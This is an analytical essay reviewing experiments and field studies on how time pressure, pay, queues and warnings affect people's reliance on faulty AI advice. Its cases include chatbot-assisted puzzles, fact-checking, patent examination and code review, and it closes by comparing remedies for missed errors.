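*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports experiments with a deadline and with pay. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, and consider it broader than automation bias. But they mainly measured how often people followed wrong advice, which is a commission error.

Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

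A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared beside each question, and people could use or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. The researchers chose which answer it gave at random for each question, so the chatbot was no more likely to be wrong on hard questions than on easy ones.

The 359 participants in the first experiment had no deadline and were not paid for accuracy. Those without the chatbot answered 45.8% of questions correctly. Those with access to it answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5% when it was set to give the wrong one. They consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

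The second of those figures overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would presumably have given the tempting answer without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. It implies that access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers reduced the number of correct answers by about 31%, even though people often didn't consult it.

People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, at 77.0 on a 100-point scale compared with 65.3 for people without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly if they happened to get more wrong advice. In the essay experiment by Zhi and colleagues, people's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly varied with when they had the chatbot or how much time they had, although the quality of their essays did. People who don't notice that the AI has misled them have little reason to check it more carefully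 next time.

### Thirty seconds per question

In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 228 people a 30-second countdown for each question and 257 no time limit. In the third, 238 people earned money for correct answers and learned after each question whether they had been right, while 212 got neither money nor feedback. In both experiments, everyone answered one randomly chosen question without the chatbot. The table shows the share of correct answers. Its two chatbot columns cover only people who used the chatbot at least twice.

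| Condition | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No countdown | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 30-second countdown | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

The countdown lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points when people worked alone and by 8 when frequent users got wrong advice, so it did not make wrong advice more harmful in percentage points. It may have done so in proportion, because the countdown reduced correct answers by 30% when people worked alone and by 41% when frequent users got wrong advice. Shaw and Nave tested whether the countdown's effect depended on the chatbot being right and found no sign that it did (p = 0.94).

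Participants overall lost 13.5 points under the countdown, both when the chatbot was right and when they had no chatbot. Frequent users lost only 9 points when the chatbot was right, which fits the researchers' conclusion that a correct chatbot can protect people from time pressure. But these users had chosen to use the chatbot, and may differ from the rest in other ways.

Hurried people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice about as often as unhurried people did (72.3% versus 74.6%), which suggests that haste did not increase overreliance. But they followed its right advice less often (67.4% versus 80.3%), and haste seems unlikely to make people reject only good advice. Some hurried people may have run out of time before they could enter the chatbot's answer. Shaw and Nave scored such cases as wrong answers and may also have counted them as failures to follow the advice.

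If so, the countdown may have increased overreliance. Suppose that running out of time explains the whole fall in following right advice, and that it happened equally often when the advice was wrong. Hurried people who finished would then have followed wrong advice about 86% of the time (72.3 ÷ 0.84), compared with 74.6% for unhurried people. The difference in the countdown's effect between right and wrong advice could also be due to chance, since the interaction was not significant (p = 0.10).

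People who reported more trust in AI were more likely to follow the chatbot's advice once they had consulted it, and this link was about equally strong with and without the countdown. However, they answered the trust questions after the task, so using the chatbot may have influenced their answers.

### Pay together with feedback

The third experiment had no time limit. People in the pay and feedback group earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer. When they consulted the chatbot, they followed wrong advice 57.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% in the other group. They followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad rather than more suspicious of the chatbot in general. This is good evidence that some people who ordinarily follow wrong advice could reject it if they had more reason to.

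But pay and feedback also raised people's accuracy on the puzzles when they worked alone, from 42.4% to 64.2%. Among all participants, accuracy when the chatbot was wrong rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. Without pay and feedback, people therefore gave 28% fewer correct answers when the chatbot was wrong than when they worked alone (11.7 ÷ 42.4). With pay and feedback, they gave 29% fewer (18.7 ÷ 64.2). People may have rejected more wrong answers mainly because they had solved more of the puzzles themselves, and so could see that the chatbot was wrong.

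Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, so the results don't show which helped. A person who follows the chatbot and learns that the answer was wrong also learns that the chatbot makes mistakes. About half of its answers were wrong, so a few questions would be enough to correct an inflated opinion of it. The researchers would have needed one group with pay alone and another with feedback alone to separate a lack of motivation from a false belief about the chatbot's accuracy.

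No participant had both the countdown and the pay, so the experiments can't show whether money helps people who are short of time. Without that result, the incentive test can't distinguish lack of time from a choice not to check.

### Paying people to admit that they don't know

A reviewer who can't tell whether an answer is right can sometimes decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total to test whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit they don't know. Each person answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could leave any answer blank or write that they didn't know.

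The researchers chose questions about details that online text rarely mentions, so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up an answer. It was wrong almost every time. In the first experiment, people could ask the model directly. In the other four, they saw one of three answers the model had given earlier. The researchers also tried stronger models, which answered most of the questions correctly, but the experiments were about how people treat a wrong answer.

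In the first two experiments, nobody earned money for accuracy. People without AI answered "I don't know" to 36% of the questions in the first experiment and 44% in the second, compared with 6% and 3% for people who could ask the AI.

In the last three experiments, half of the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Answering "I don't know" did not change their pay. In the third experiment, people were told about the payments once, at the start. In the fourth and fifth, they were reminded at every question, and in the fifth the AI's answer also appeared automatically.

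| Experiment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third, no pay | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, pay | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no pay | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, pay | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, no pay | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, pay | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Pay made people rely on the AI less. In the third experiment, people asked for its answer on an average of 4.93 out of six questions, down from 5.44, and in the fourth the average fell from 5.27 to 4.53. People with AI also gave more correct answers when they had money at stake.

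In the fourth and fifth experiments, pay did not help people without AI answer more questions correctly, so they probably knew no more than before and had no useful way of finding out. People with AI must therefore have improved when paid by keeping answers they would otherwise have given up. Without pay, people lost between 61% and 74% of the correct answers they would have given alone when they had AI, depending on the experiment. With pay, they lost between 41% and 48%. Pay therefore seems to have reduced the share of people's own correct answers that the AI displaced, unlike the pay and feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiment.

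Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked up answers elsewhere, so some of those with money at stake may have searched the web. People without AI had the same reason to search, but pay did not improve their accuracy in two of the three experiments.

Even with pay, people with AI answered "I don't know" far less often than people without it. In the fifth experiment, pay raised the share of these answers from 1% to 7% among people with AI, while people without AI gave them 35% of the time even when nothing was at stake. The researchers had predicted that pay would increase these answers less among people with AI, but they found no significant evidence of this in any of the three experiments. The increases with and without AI were similar in percentage points. The proportional increase was much larger with AI, but only because the starting rate was close to zero.

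People's confidence helps to explain why pay had so little effect on their willingness to abstain. With equal gains and losses, answering earns money on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. In the third experiment, people who had both AI and pay rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. If we read that rating as a probability, they expected to gain 4.7 cents from each answer, but they lost about 6.4 cents per question. A higher payment would have made answering look even more attractive to them. They needed to learn that the AI was wrong, but the experiments gave them no feedback.

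This result fits over-trust better than lack of time, since the researchers describe no deadline in any of the experiments. But people received a flat fee of £0.30, so they had a reason to finish quickly. Like people in the face-matching experiment, they had nothing on the screen to check an answer against and could only search their memories. The AI was also almost always wrong, and nobody has tested whether people abstain as rarely when it is usually right.

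### Fact-checkers who worked longer

In a Google DeepMind study, a bonus made people work more slowly but did not make them rely less on an AI fact-checker's wrong verdicts. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were accurate. Participants could research each sentence online, and some also saw the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict. The main analysis covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. Its verdicts were correct for 60.5% of them.

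All participants earned an hourly wage and were told to put quality before quantity. In the bonus groups, anyone who got at least 80% of their ratings right received a bonus equal to the hourly wage.

On the sentences that the AI got wrong, the bonus raised the accuracy of people working alone from 61.4% to 67.1%. For people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, the regression coefficients imply an accuracy of roughly 42% without the bonus and 40% with it. The AI therefore lowered accuracy at least as much when the bonus gave people more reason to be careful.

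Lack of time is an unlikely explanation, because people were paid for the extra minutes and used them. Perhaps they read the AI's argument instead of looking for evidence against it. People who saw only the search results and the quotations that the AI had selected were no less accurate than unaided people on the sentences that the AI got wrong, with or without the bonus. This suggests that the AI's reasoning and verdict, rather than the evidence it had found, misled people.

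The bonus may also have been a weak incentive for many participants. The average participant got about 70% of these difficult sentences right, and someone who expected to score well below 80% had little to gain from a small improvement. The groups with both AI and the bonus also took part a week later than their comparison groups, although Jain and colleagues drew all of them from the same pool of workers.

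### A deduction and a deadline for judging hotel reviews

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) compared pay and a deadline in the same experiment, and its results are harder to interpret. In the 2025 revision, 302 people judged whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The researchers selected the reviews so that the AI was right about half of them.

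Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes:

- a bonus of $0.50 for each right answer
- the same bonus, with a deduction of $0.80 for each wrong answer
- the bonus of $0.50, but only for right answers given within 30 seconds

One group of participants saw the AI's advice without an explanation. A second group also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI, and a third saw the advice with an explanation written by ChatGPT.

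Haduong and Smith measured how often people who were wrong at first switched to the AI's right answer, and how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the AI was wrong. With the deduction, people who saw ChatGPT's explanations did both less often. People who saw no explanation kept their right answers less often, and people who saw highlighted words switched to the AI's right answers more often.

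The deduction made people spend 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed, probably because people can barely do this task. In earlier research, they correctly told genuine reviews from fake ones only 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If so, looking harder at a review rarely exposes a mistake, which means that *q* in the checking inequality is close to zero and no realistic payment would make the check worthwhile.

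Every condition in the experiment also paid for accuracy. The deduction raised the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer from $0.50 to $1.30, so it tested the effect of increasing an existing incentive. Overall accuracy was a poor measure of reliance because the AI was right half of the time and people working without it were right only slightly more often. Following it more or less often would have changed their scores very little.

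The deadline had a more consistent effect. Accuracy fell slightly, and among people who saw either kind of explanation, both measures of good judgement got worse. Haduong and Smith attribute this partly to people relying more heavily on the AI, and one participant reported going along with it on the timed reviews. But greater reliance should have made people switch to the AI's answer more often whether it was right or wrong. Instead, they took right advice less often and wrong advice more often. They became worse at telling the two apart (in signal detection terms, their sensitivity fell), as we would expect if haste made them read less carefully.

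Participants took about 20 seconds per review with a 30-second deadline and about 30 seconds without one, so the deadline left them some unused time. As with the timer in the alien puzzles, people seem to have hurried more than they had to.

The paper's regressions don't separate the harm caused by the deadline from the harm caused by the deduction, because they use a single coefficient for "pressure", which apparently treats the three payment schemes as equal steps on one scale. That coefficient is negative for keeping one's own right answer (−0.043, p < 0.001), although the text describes only the type of explanation as a significant predictor.

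Unless the researchers reversed the trust scale, the coefficients mean that people who said they trusted the AI adviser more tended to switch to its answers less often, whether the advice was right or wrong. That would be evidence against a simple account in which stated trust explains why people follow wrong advice.

### A trial with three penalties

Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky of Clemson University registered their object-counting trial, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, in August 2026. Its design avoids some of these problems. The plan is for 400 participants to complete three rounds of 30 tasks each. They get the AI's recommendations in one of the first two rounds and work alone in the other, as a control. In the third, they can buy access to the AI.

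The AI is right two-thirds of the time for every participant. A right answer earns $0.25, and the researchers randomly assign each participant one of three penalties for a wrong answer. The table shows how much a participant would earn on average by always following the AI, and how much more they would earn if they checked and always found the right answer.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected earnings per task from following the AI | Expected gain per task from a perfect check |
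| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.125 | 12.5 cents | 12.5 cents |
| $0.25 | 8.3 cents | 16.7 cents |
| $0.375 | 4.2 cents | 20.8 cents |

Participants who can't count the objects in time should still follow the AI at every penalty, since following it earns money on average, but those who can count them have more reason to count as the penalty rises. Participants' stated beliefs about the AI's accuracy will show whether those who follow it despite a high penalty overestimate its accuracy.

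The trial logged separately whether participants revealed the AI's answer and whether they pressed the button to adopt it, but these logs only partly show who checked the answer. A participant who revealed the answer and then entered a different number probably counted the objects. One who typed in the AI's number by hand may have counted the objects and agreed, or may have copied the answer without using the button.

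Willingness to pay for the AI will be a rough measure of how much participants value it. The researchers will draw its price at random between $0.05 and $1.05, and participants will get access if they offered at least that much. With the middle penalty, a person who expects the AI to raise their accuracy by more than 7 percentage points should value it at more than $1.05 for the round. But an offer of $1.05 already guarantees access, so offering more makes no difference.

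The trial has about 133 people per penalty, so it may also miss modest differences between the penalty groups. The researchers calculate that they can detect a change of 1.9 percentage points in accuracy between working with and without AI. On the same assumptions, they could reliably detect a difference in that change between two penalty groups only if it were at least about 4.7 points.

Despite its title, the trial gives everyone the same fixed time for each task. The results can therefore show whether people respond to a higher penalty under that limit, but not whether they would respond more if they had longer to count. Adding a second time limit, with the same three penalties, would show whether money changes people's behaviour only when they have time to check. The researchers planned to finish collecting data on 7 October 2026, and the registration, last updated on 15 September, lists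 no results.

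## Caseload and queue length in real workplaces

Outside the laboratory, reviewers often have a queue to work through, but rarely a time limit on each item or a payment for each right answer. A physician with 50 unanswered messages can spend ten minutes on one, but the other 49 then wait ten minutes longer.

### How a queue differs from a countdown

Suppose the physician has 150 minutes a day for messages and a proper check takes 3 minutes. The physician can then check 50 drafted replies a day. If 100 arrive, there are only 1.5 minutes for each on average, but the physician can still check 50 properly and send the other 50 unread. A 1.5-minute countdown on every draft would prevent any proper check. In the formula *v* × *d* for the share of errors caught, the countdown reduces *v* to zero, while the queue limits *v* to 50%.

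Trust then influences which 50 the physician checks. A physician who can guess which drafts are faulty may catch most of the errors with half the checks.

Each check also delays every message behind it, and the delay grows steeply as the physician gets busier. If messages arrive at random and one physician answers them in order, the average wait before the physician starts on a message is

wait = *λ* × *E*(*S*²) ÷ [2 × (1 − *λ* × *E*(*S*))]

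Here *λ* is the number of messages that arrive per minute, *S* is the time one message takes, and *E* stands for the average. If ten messages arrive per hour and each takes 3 minutes, the average wait is 1.5 minutes. If a check adds 2 minutes to every message, the average wait rises to 12.5 minutes. At 6 minutes per message, the physician can't keep up and the queue grows without limit. These delays are part of *c*, the cost of a check in the checking inequality.

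AI drafts can lengthen the queue even if they save time on average, because the wait also depends on how much handling times vary. Suppose every reply takes 5 minutes without AI. With AI, 90% of replies take 2 minutes, but 10% take 30 because the draft needs a lot of correction or an error leads to a complaint. The average handling time falls to 4.8 minutes, but the wait rises from 12.5 minutes to 39. *Queue & AI* (2026) warns of this kind of paradox in workplaces where AI produces drafts easily and busy experts have to check them.

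A queue can also remain too long for months, whereas a countdown in an experiment ends when the experiment does. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that even motivated supervisors can review only so much. In its example, an agency receives three times as many applications because applicants use AI to develop their products. If better screening halves the agency's error rate, the number of harmful approvals still rises by 50% (3 × 0.5 = 1.5).

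### A queue in the laboratory

No published experiment seems to have varied the number of AI drafts waiting for review while holding their accuracy fixed. The closest is *Algorithm Reliance* (Snyder, Keppler and Leider, 2026), which varied how fast customers arrived and how good an algorithm's advice was. Some participants worked without the algorithm. According to the University of Michigan's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, about 400 people took part.

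In an experiment by Snyder and colleagues, participants recommended jokes to simulated customers. They saw each customer's ratings of four jokes, then chose one of eight others. They could click a button that showed the algorithm's choice and selected it for submission. The instructions for the busy group with the better algorithm describe five rounds of five minutes, with a new customer every 8 seconds on average. Waiting customers appeared as a line of yellow circles. Participants earned more when a customer liked the joke and when the customer got it quickly, counting time in line. A slow decision therefore reduced what they could earn from everyone behind that customer.

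People were more willing to use the algorithm's advice when customers arrived faster and when the algorithm was better. Those with the better algorithm made better recommendations than people without an algorithm, so their greater reliance seems to have helped, as it did in the drone experiments. But the algorithm shortened customers' total time only when it was the better one and the load was high. In that condition, people increasingly defaulted to its advice in later rounds.

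The longer queue may have changed people's trust in the algorithm as well as the pressure on them. *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the effect of load grew over time because busier participants had more chances to use the algorithm and see how it performed. Giving everyone the same amount of experience with the algorithm before changing the load would separate the two effects. The task also differs from reviewing drafts because participants had to guess a customer's taste and had no evidence that could prove a recommendation wrong.

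### Clinic reminders that physicians ignore

Clinicians dismiss most of the alerts that their computer systems give them, a problem often called alert fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used clinic records to test two explanations. One is overload, in which clinicians have too little time or attention to pick out the useful alerts. The other is desensitisation, in which they respond less to an alert the longer they have been receiving it.

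The records covered 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners in and around New York City between January 2010 and June 2013. They included about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The table shows how the researchers used the reminders to test each explanation.

| Explanation | What they measured | What it predicted | What they found |
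| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overload from the amount of work | Patients and visits per year | Busier clinicians accept fewer reminders | No association |
| Overload from complex work | Reminders per visit | Acceptance falls as reminders increase | 30% lower for each extra reminder |
| Overload from uninformative alerts | Share of reminders repeated for the same patient within a year | Acceptance falls as repeats increase | 10% lower for each extra 5 percentage points |
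| Desensitisation | Monthly acceptance of six new reminders | An early peak, then a decline | This pattern for one reminder in six |

The reminder whose results fitted desensitisation was the one for flu vaccination. Ancker and colleagues suspect that acceptance fell because patients who came late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

The 30% fall in the acceptance rate can leave the number of reminders accepted almost unchanged. Suppose a clinician accepts 20% of reminders when there are three per visit, which is 0.60 reminders per visit. With four per visit, the rate falls to 14%, which is 0.56. We would expect this pattern if clinicians had a fixed amount of time for reminders at each visit, but also if the fourth reminder were usually less useful than the first three. A clinician may also reject a repeated reminder because the patient has already refused the vaccine.

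The lack of an association with visits per year is weak evidence that a long queue does no harm. A part-time physician can see few patients in a year and still be rushed on every working day. Ancker and colleagues had no information about time pressure, interruptions or other tasks. In a 2026 interview study, *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, hospital staff named time pressure and information overload as causes of alert fatigue. They also described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for another reason. The reminders in the New York clinics usually appeared at that moment too.

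Overload could cause physicians both to disregard a machine's alerts and to accept its faulty drafts, because the quickest way to get to the next task is to dismiss the alert or send the draft. If so, a heavy workload need not increase reliance on machines in general.

### Patent examiners with fewer hours per application

*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) studied examiners at the US Patent Office, who had no machine advice to trust. An examiner has to grant a patent unless they can state a legal ground for rejecting it, so approval is less work than rejection, as it is for a physician with a finished draft on the screen.

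With each promotion, the Patent Office expects examiners to spend 10% to 15% less time on each application. For applications about artificial intelligence, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at grade GS-7 to 23.4 hours at GS-14. The office checks output against a quota every two weeks, so examiners can spend longer on one application and make up the time on another, much as a physician can with a queue.

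Frakes and Wasserman used data on more than a million applications and about 9,000 examiners to compare each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. This comparison cancels out any lasting difference between strict and lenient examiners. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so examiners should not receive better inventions after promotion. Examiners also spend different lengths of time in each grade, which allowed the researchers to separate the effect of promotion from that of experience.

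The next table compares GS-14 with GS-7. Where it gives a range, the smaller figure adjusts for years of experience.

| Outcome | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Applications granted | +10.3 to +18.6 |
| Share of rejections on the ground that the invention was obvious | −4.6 to −5.0 |
| Share of cited earlier work that the examiner found | −2.0 to −5.1 |
| US patents that the European and Japanese offices both allowed | −7.0 |

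Rejecting an invention as obvious takes longer than most other rejections, because the examiner often has to find several earlier inventions and explain how they fit together. Frakes and Wasserman therefore expected these rejections to fall most when time was short, and found that they did. The European and Japanese offices apply similar standards but spend more on each application. They allowed fewer of the patents that US examiners granted at GS-14, which suggests that many of the extra US approvals were mistakes.

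A rough calculation indicates how weak those extra patents may have been. The researchers estimate that the grant rate would fall from 68% to about 54% if everyone had as much time as a GS-7 examiner. If GS-14 examiners' grant rate is 10.3 points higher than this 54%, the extra patents make up 16% of what they grant. To lower the average foreign allowance rate by 7 points, the extra patents would have to be about 44 points less likely to succeed abroad than the others (7 ÷ 0.16). With the larger estimate of 18.6 points, the gap is about 27 points. Both results assume that promotion has the same effect on inventions whose owners apply abroad as on the rest.

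Lighter supervision could also explain some of the rise, because examiners gain authority to approve applications themselves at the top grades. But grant rates also rose after earlier promotions, which brought no formal change in supervision, and then gradually fell while examiners stayed in the same grade. For supervision to explain this pattern, supervisors would have to relax their checks at each promotion and then gradually tighten them. Frakes and Wasserman think it more likely that examiners slowly adjusted to having less time. Pay is an unlikely explanation, since it kept rising within each grade while grant rates fell.

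The patent data are somewhat like the no-AI groups in an experiment on deadlines. They show that cutting reviewers' time roughly in half can make them approve considerably more, even when they have no machine to defer to. So if physicians approve more faulty drafts when their queues are long, that alone is not evidence of automation bias. The size of the effect may be different for physicians, because a patent examiner spends 19 hours on an average application and a physician spends minutes on a message.

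### Software reviewers after output doubled

Software companies usually have a second developer review each proposed code change, called a pull request, before adding it to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this process at a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that developers should use AI to double the number of their pull requests that passed review. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

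The average developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more developers were active. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
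| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total roughly tripled, so about nine times as many had no human review. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. Like the clinicians with more reminders per visit, reviewers seem to have put about the same effort into careful responses as before and given the rest the quickest response. Comments are only a rough sign of careful review, though, since a reviewer can read code closely and find nothing to say.

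Pull requests whose reviews included a comment also became slower to complete. Before the increase, 90% of them went from first edit to completion within about 63 hours. That time peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. For all pull requests, the time peaked at about 66 hours and then fell because more of them bypassed careful human review. These times include waiting, so they do not measure how long anyone spent reading code.

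Over-trust in AI-written code does not obviously explain the missing reviews. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments. If reviewers had skipped code because they trusted the AI that wrote it, they should have skipped the labelled pull requests more often. But they may have trusted the automated reviewer, which checked both kinds. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some pull requests automatically, so a missing review was not always a reviewer's choice.

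In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said the volume of code could lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews, and they worried about relying too much on AI review. Developers who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up. This doesn't show that AI review fails to help, because developers with the longest queues may have been the most likely to adopt it.

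### Why few reverts do not prove that review still works

When a change causes trouble, developers can undo it with another pull request, called a revert. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and a developer's share did not rise after they started using AI. Compared with their other work, developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

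But developers revert a change only if they notice the problem, trace it to that change and decide that reverting is easier than repairing the code. A security flaw may go unnoticed until someone exploits it. Code that is hard to maintain may cause no trouble until another developer has to alter it months later, when too much other code depends on it to revert it. Such defects had little time to surface in changes made during the last months of the study.

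Rapid growth also makes the share of reverts look smaller. Suppose developers revert 2% of pull requests, always three months later, and the number of new pull requests grows by 10% a month. Each month's reverts then come from the smaller group of pull requests made three months earlier, so the measured share is only 1.5% (2% ÷ 1.1³). At the company, the total grew by about 9% a month.

Even an exact count of missed defects would not show how well people reviewed the code. If 10% of changes are faulty and reviewers catch 60% of those, faulty changes that get through make up 4% of the total. If a better AI lowers the faulty share to 5% and hurried reviewers catch only 20% of those, the figure is still 4%. Developers at the company gained access to several new AI models during the study, so both the AI and the reviewing may have changed.

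### Comparing busy periods with quiet ones

Comparing busy and quiet weeks to study haste has the same problem, because an AI in a clinic or a software company gets different work at different times. If difficult messages are more common in a clinic's busy weeks, the AI may make more errors and physicians may find each error harder to spot.

Suppose a physician misses 20% of the errors in routine replies and 50% of those in complicated ones, however long the queue is. If complicated replies contain a quarter of the errors in quiet weeks and three-quarters in busy weeks, the overall miss rate rises from 27.5% to 42.5%. The longer queue would appear to raise the miss rate by 15 percentage points even though it had no effect. A rush of simple questions could hide a real effect in the same way.

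Improvements in the AI can also change the miss rate. *Flow-by-Flow* notes that human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If a company introduces a more accurate model just as its queues grow longer, reviewers may miss a larger share because errors are rarer or because the queues are longer.

The people whose work needs reviewing may also differ. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests in public AI software projects run by 224 organisations. Those with traces of AI use were less likely to get a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor, so it seems to come more from who used AI than from how reviewers treated AI-written code. One group, which the paper calls fleet operators, already had a review rate of only about 50% in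 early 2024, before coding agents came into use. Their rate later fell below 30%, a drop that their low starting rate does not explain.

Careful review can also lengthen a queue. A physician who checks every draft works more slowly, builds up a longer queue and misses fewer errors. A hospital that compared its physicians might then find that those with the longest queues missed the fewest errors, even if a longer queue would make any given physician miss more.

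A clinic could avoid most of these problems by assigning incoming messages at random, with some physicians getting more than others. It could plant the same errors in every physician's drafts and stop any faulty reply before it reached a patient. At each caseload, some physicians would have to work without AI as a control. The clinic would also need to run the experiment long enough for a backlog to build up, and to follow each reply after the physician approved it. *Queue & AI* recommends such follow-up because work that looks finished can come back as corrections and complaints, which lengthen the queue again.

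## Which remedy works for which cause

In the hypothetical experiment that introduced the two-by-two comparison, hurried reviewers with AI missed 60% of errors. If 50 of 1,000 drafts contain an error, these reviewers would miss 30. Giving reviewers ample time would cut that to 15. Removing the AI's effect, so that they did as well as hurried reviewers without AI, would cut it to 17.5. Doing both would cut it to 10. Extra time is therefore the better single remedy here, but with other figures, removing the AI's effect could be better.

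### How the ranking can change

The middle column of the table changes two of the invented figures. Unhurried people with AI miss 45% of errors instead of 30%, and hurried people without AI miss 25% instead of 35%. The last column applies Shaw and Nave's results to 50 wrong chatbot answers and treats the 30-second countdown as the lack of time.

| Remedy | Missed, original figures | Missed, changed figures | Missed, Shaw and Nave's figures |
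| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30 | 30 | 44 |
| Ample time | 15 | 22.5 | 40 |
| Removing the AI's effect | 17.5 | 12.5 | 34 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 27 |

Giving reviewers more time works better than removing the AI's influence whenever unhurried people with AI miss fewer errors than hurried people without it. The size of the interaction between time pressure and AI doesn't affect which remedy works better, because either one removes the interaction. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, removing the chatbot's influence would have helped more than removing the countdown, but this comparison is rough because the figures with the chatbot cover only people who chose to use it at least twice.

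A hospital wants its physicians to reject faulty AI drafts and still benefit from sound ones. Removing the AI would take away that benefit. In the alien puzzles, hurried people scored 74 when they saw the AI's advice first and only 51 without AI.

The figure for each remedy is the most it could achieve. In the middle column, removing the AI's whole effect prevents 17.5 misses and ample time prevents 7.5. A course that removed only 40% of the AI's effect would prevent 7, slightly fewer than ample time. So even when over-trust causes more misses than lack of time, extra time may be the better choice.

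Giving reviewers ample time also adds work. If it means two more minutes per draft, 1,000 drafts take another 33 hours. With the original figures, that prevents 15 misses, or one for every 133 minutes of extra review. The extra time is worthwhile only if a missed error would take longer than that to put right. Lijo calls a threshold of this kind the break-even defect cost, and uses it to judge whether an AI tool's time savings justify the errors it adds.

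### Warnings and training

The simplest remedy for over-trust is to tell people that the system makes mistakes. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested such a warning with 93 people, mostly psychology students, who played recruiters. For each of two jobs, a dashboard rated ten applicants, and participants had up to ten minutes to choose the best five. Each time, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise.

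Everyone received basic instructions. One group also learned that similar systems had made errors and that they should check all relevant information before deciding. Another learned that EU data protection law made them responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

| | Basic instructions | Warned of errors | Reminded of responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
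| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Seconds on interview transcripts, second job | 15.2 | 32.2 | 17.8 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of their decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning significantly increased both measures of checking in the table, but the reminder of responsibility did not. Neither significantly changed how many suitable applicants people chose, though there was little room for improvement because every group already chose more than four of the five.

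Some of the extra checking also went to material that could not reveal the planted errors. For the second job, the significant increases were all in the transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot. A warning that only makes people look at more pages may do little to raise *d* in the formula *v* × *d*, where *d* is the chance that a check exposes the error. Yet people who received the warning rated their decisions significantly higher than people who received basic instructions rated theirs, so the warning may have reassured them more than it helped them.

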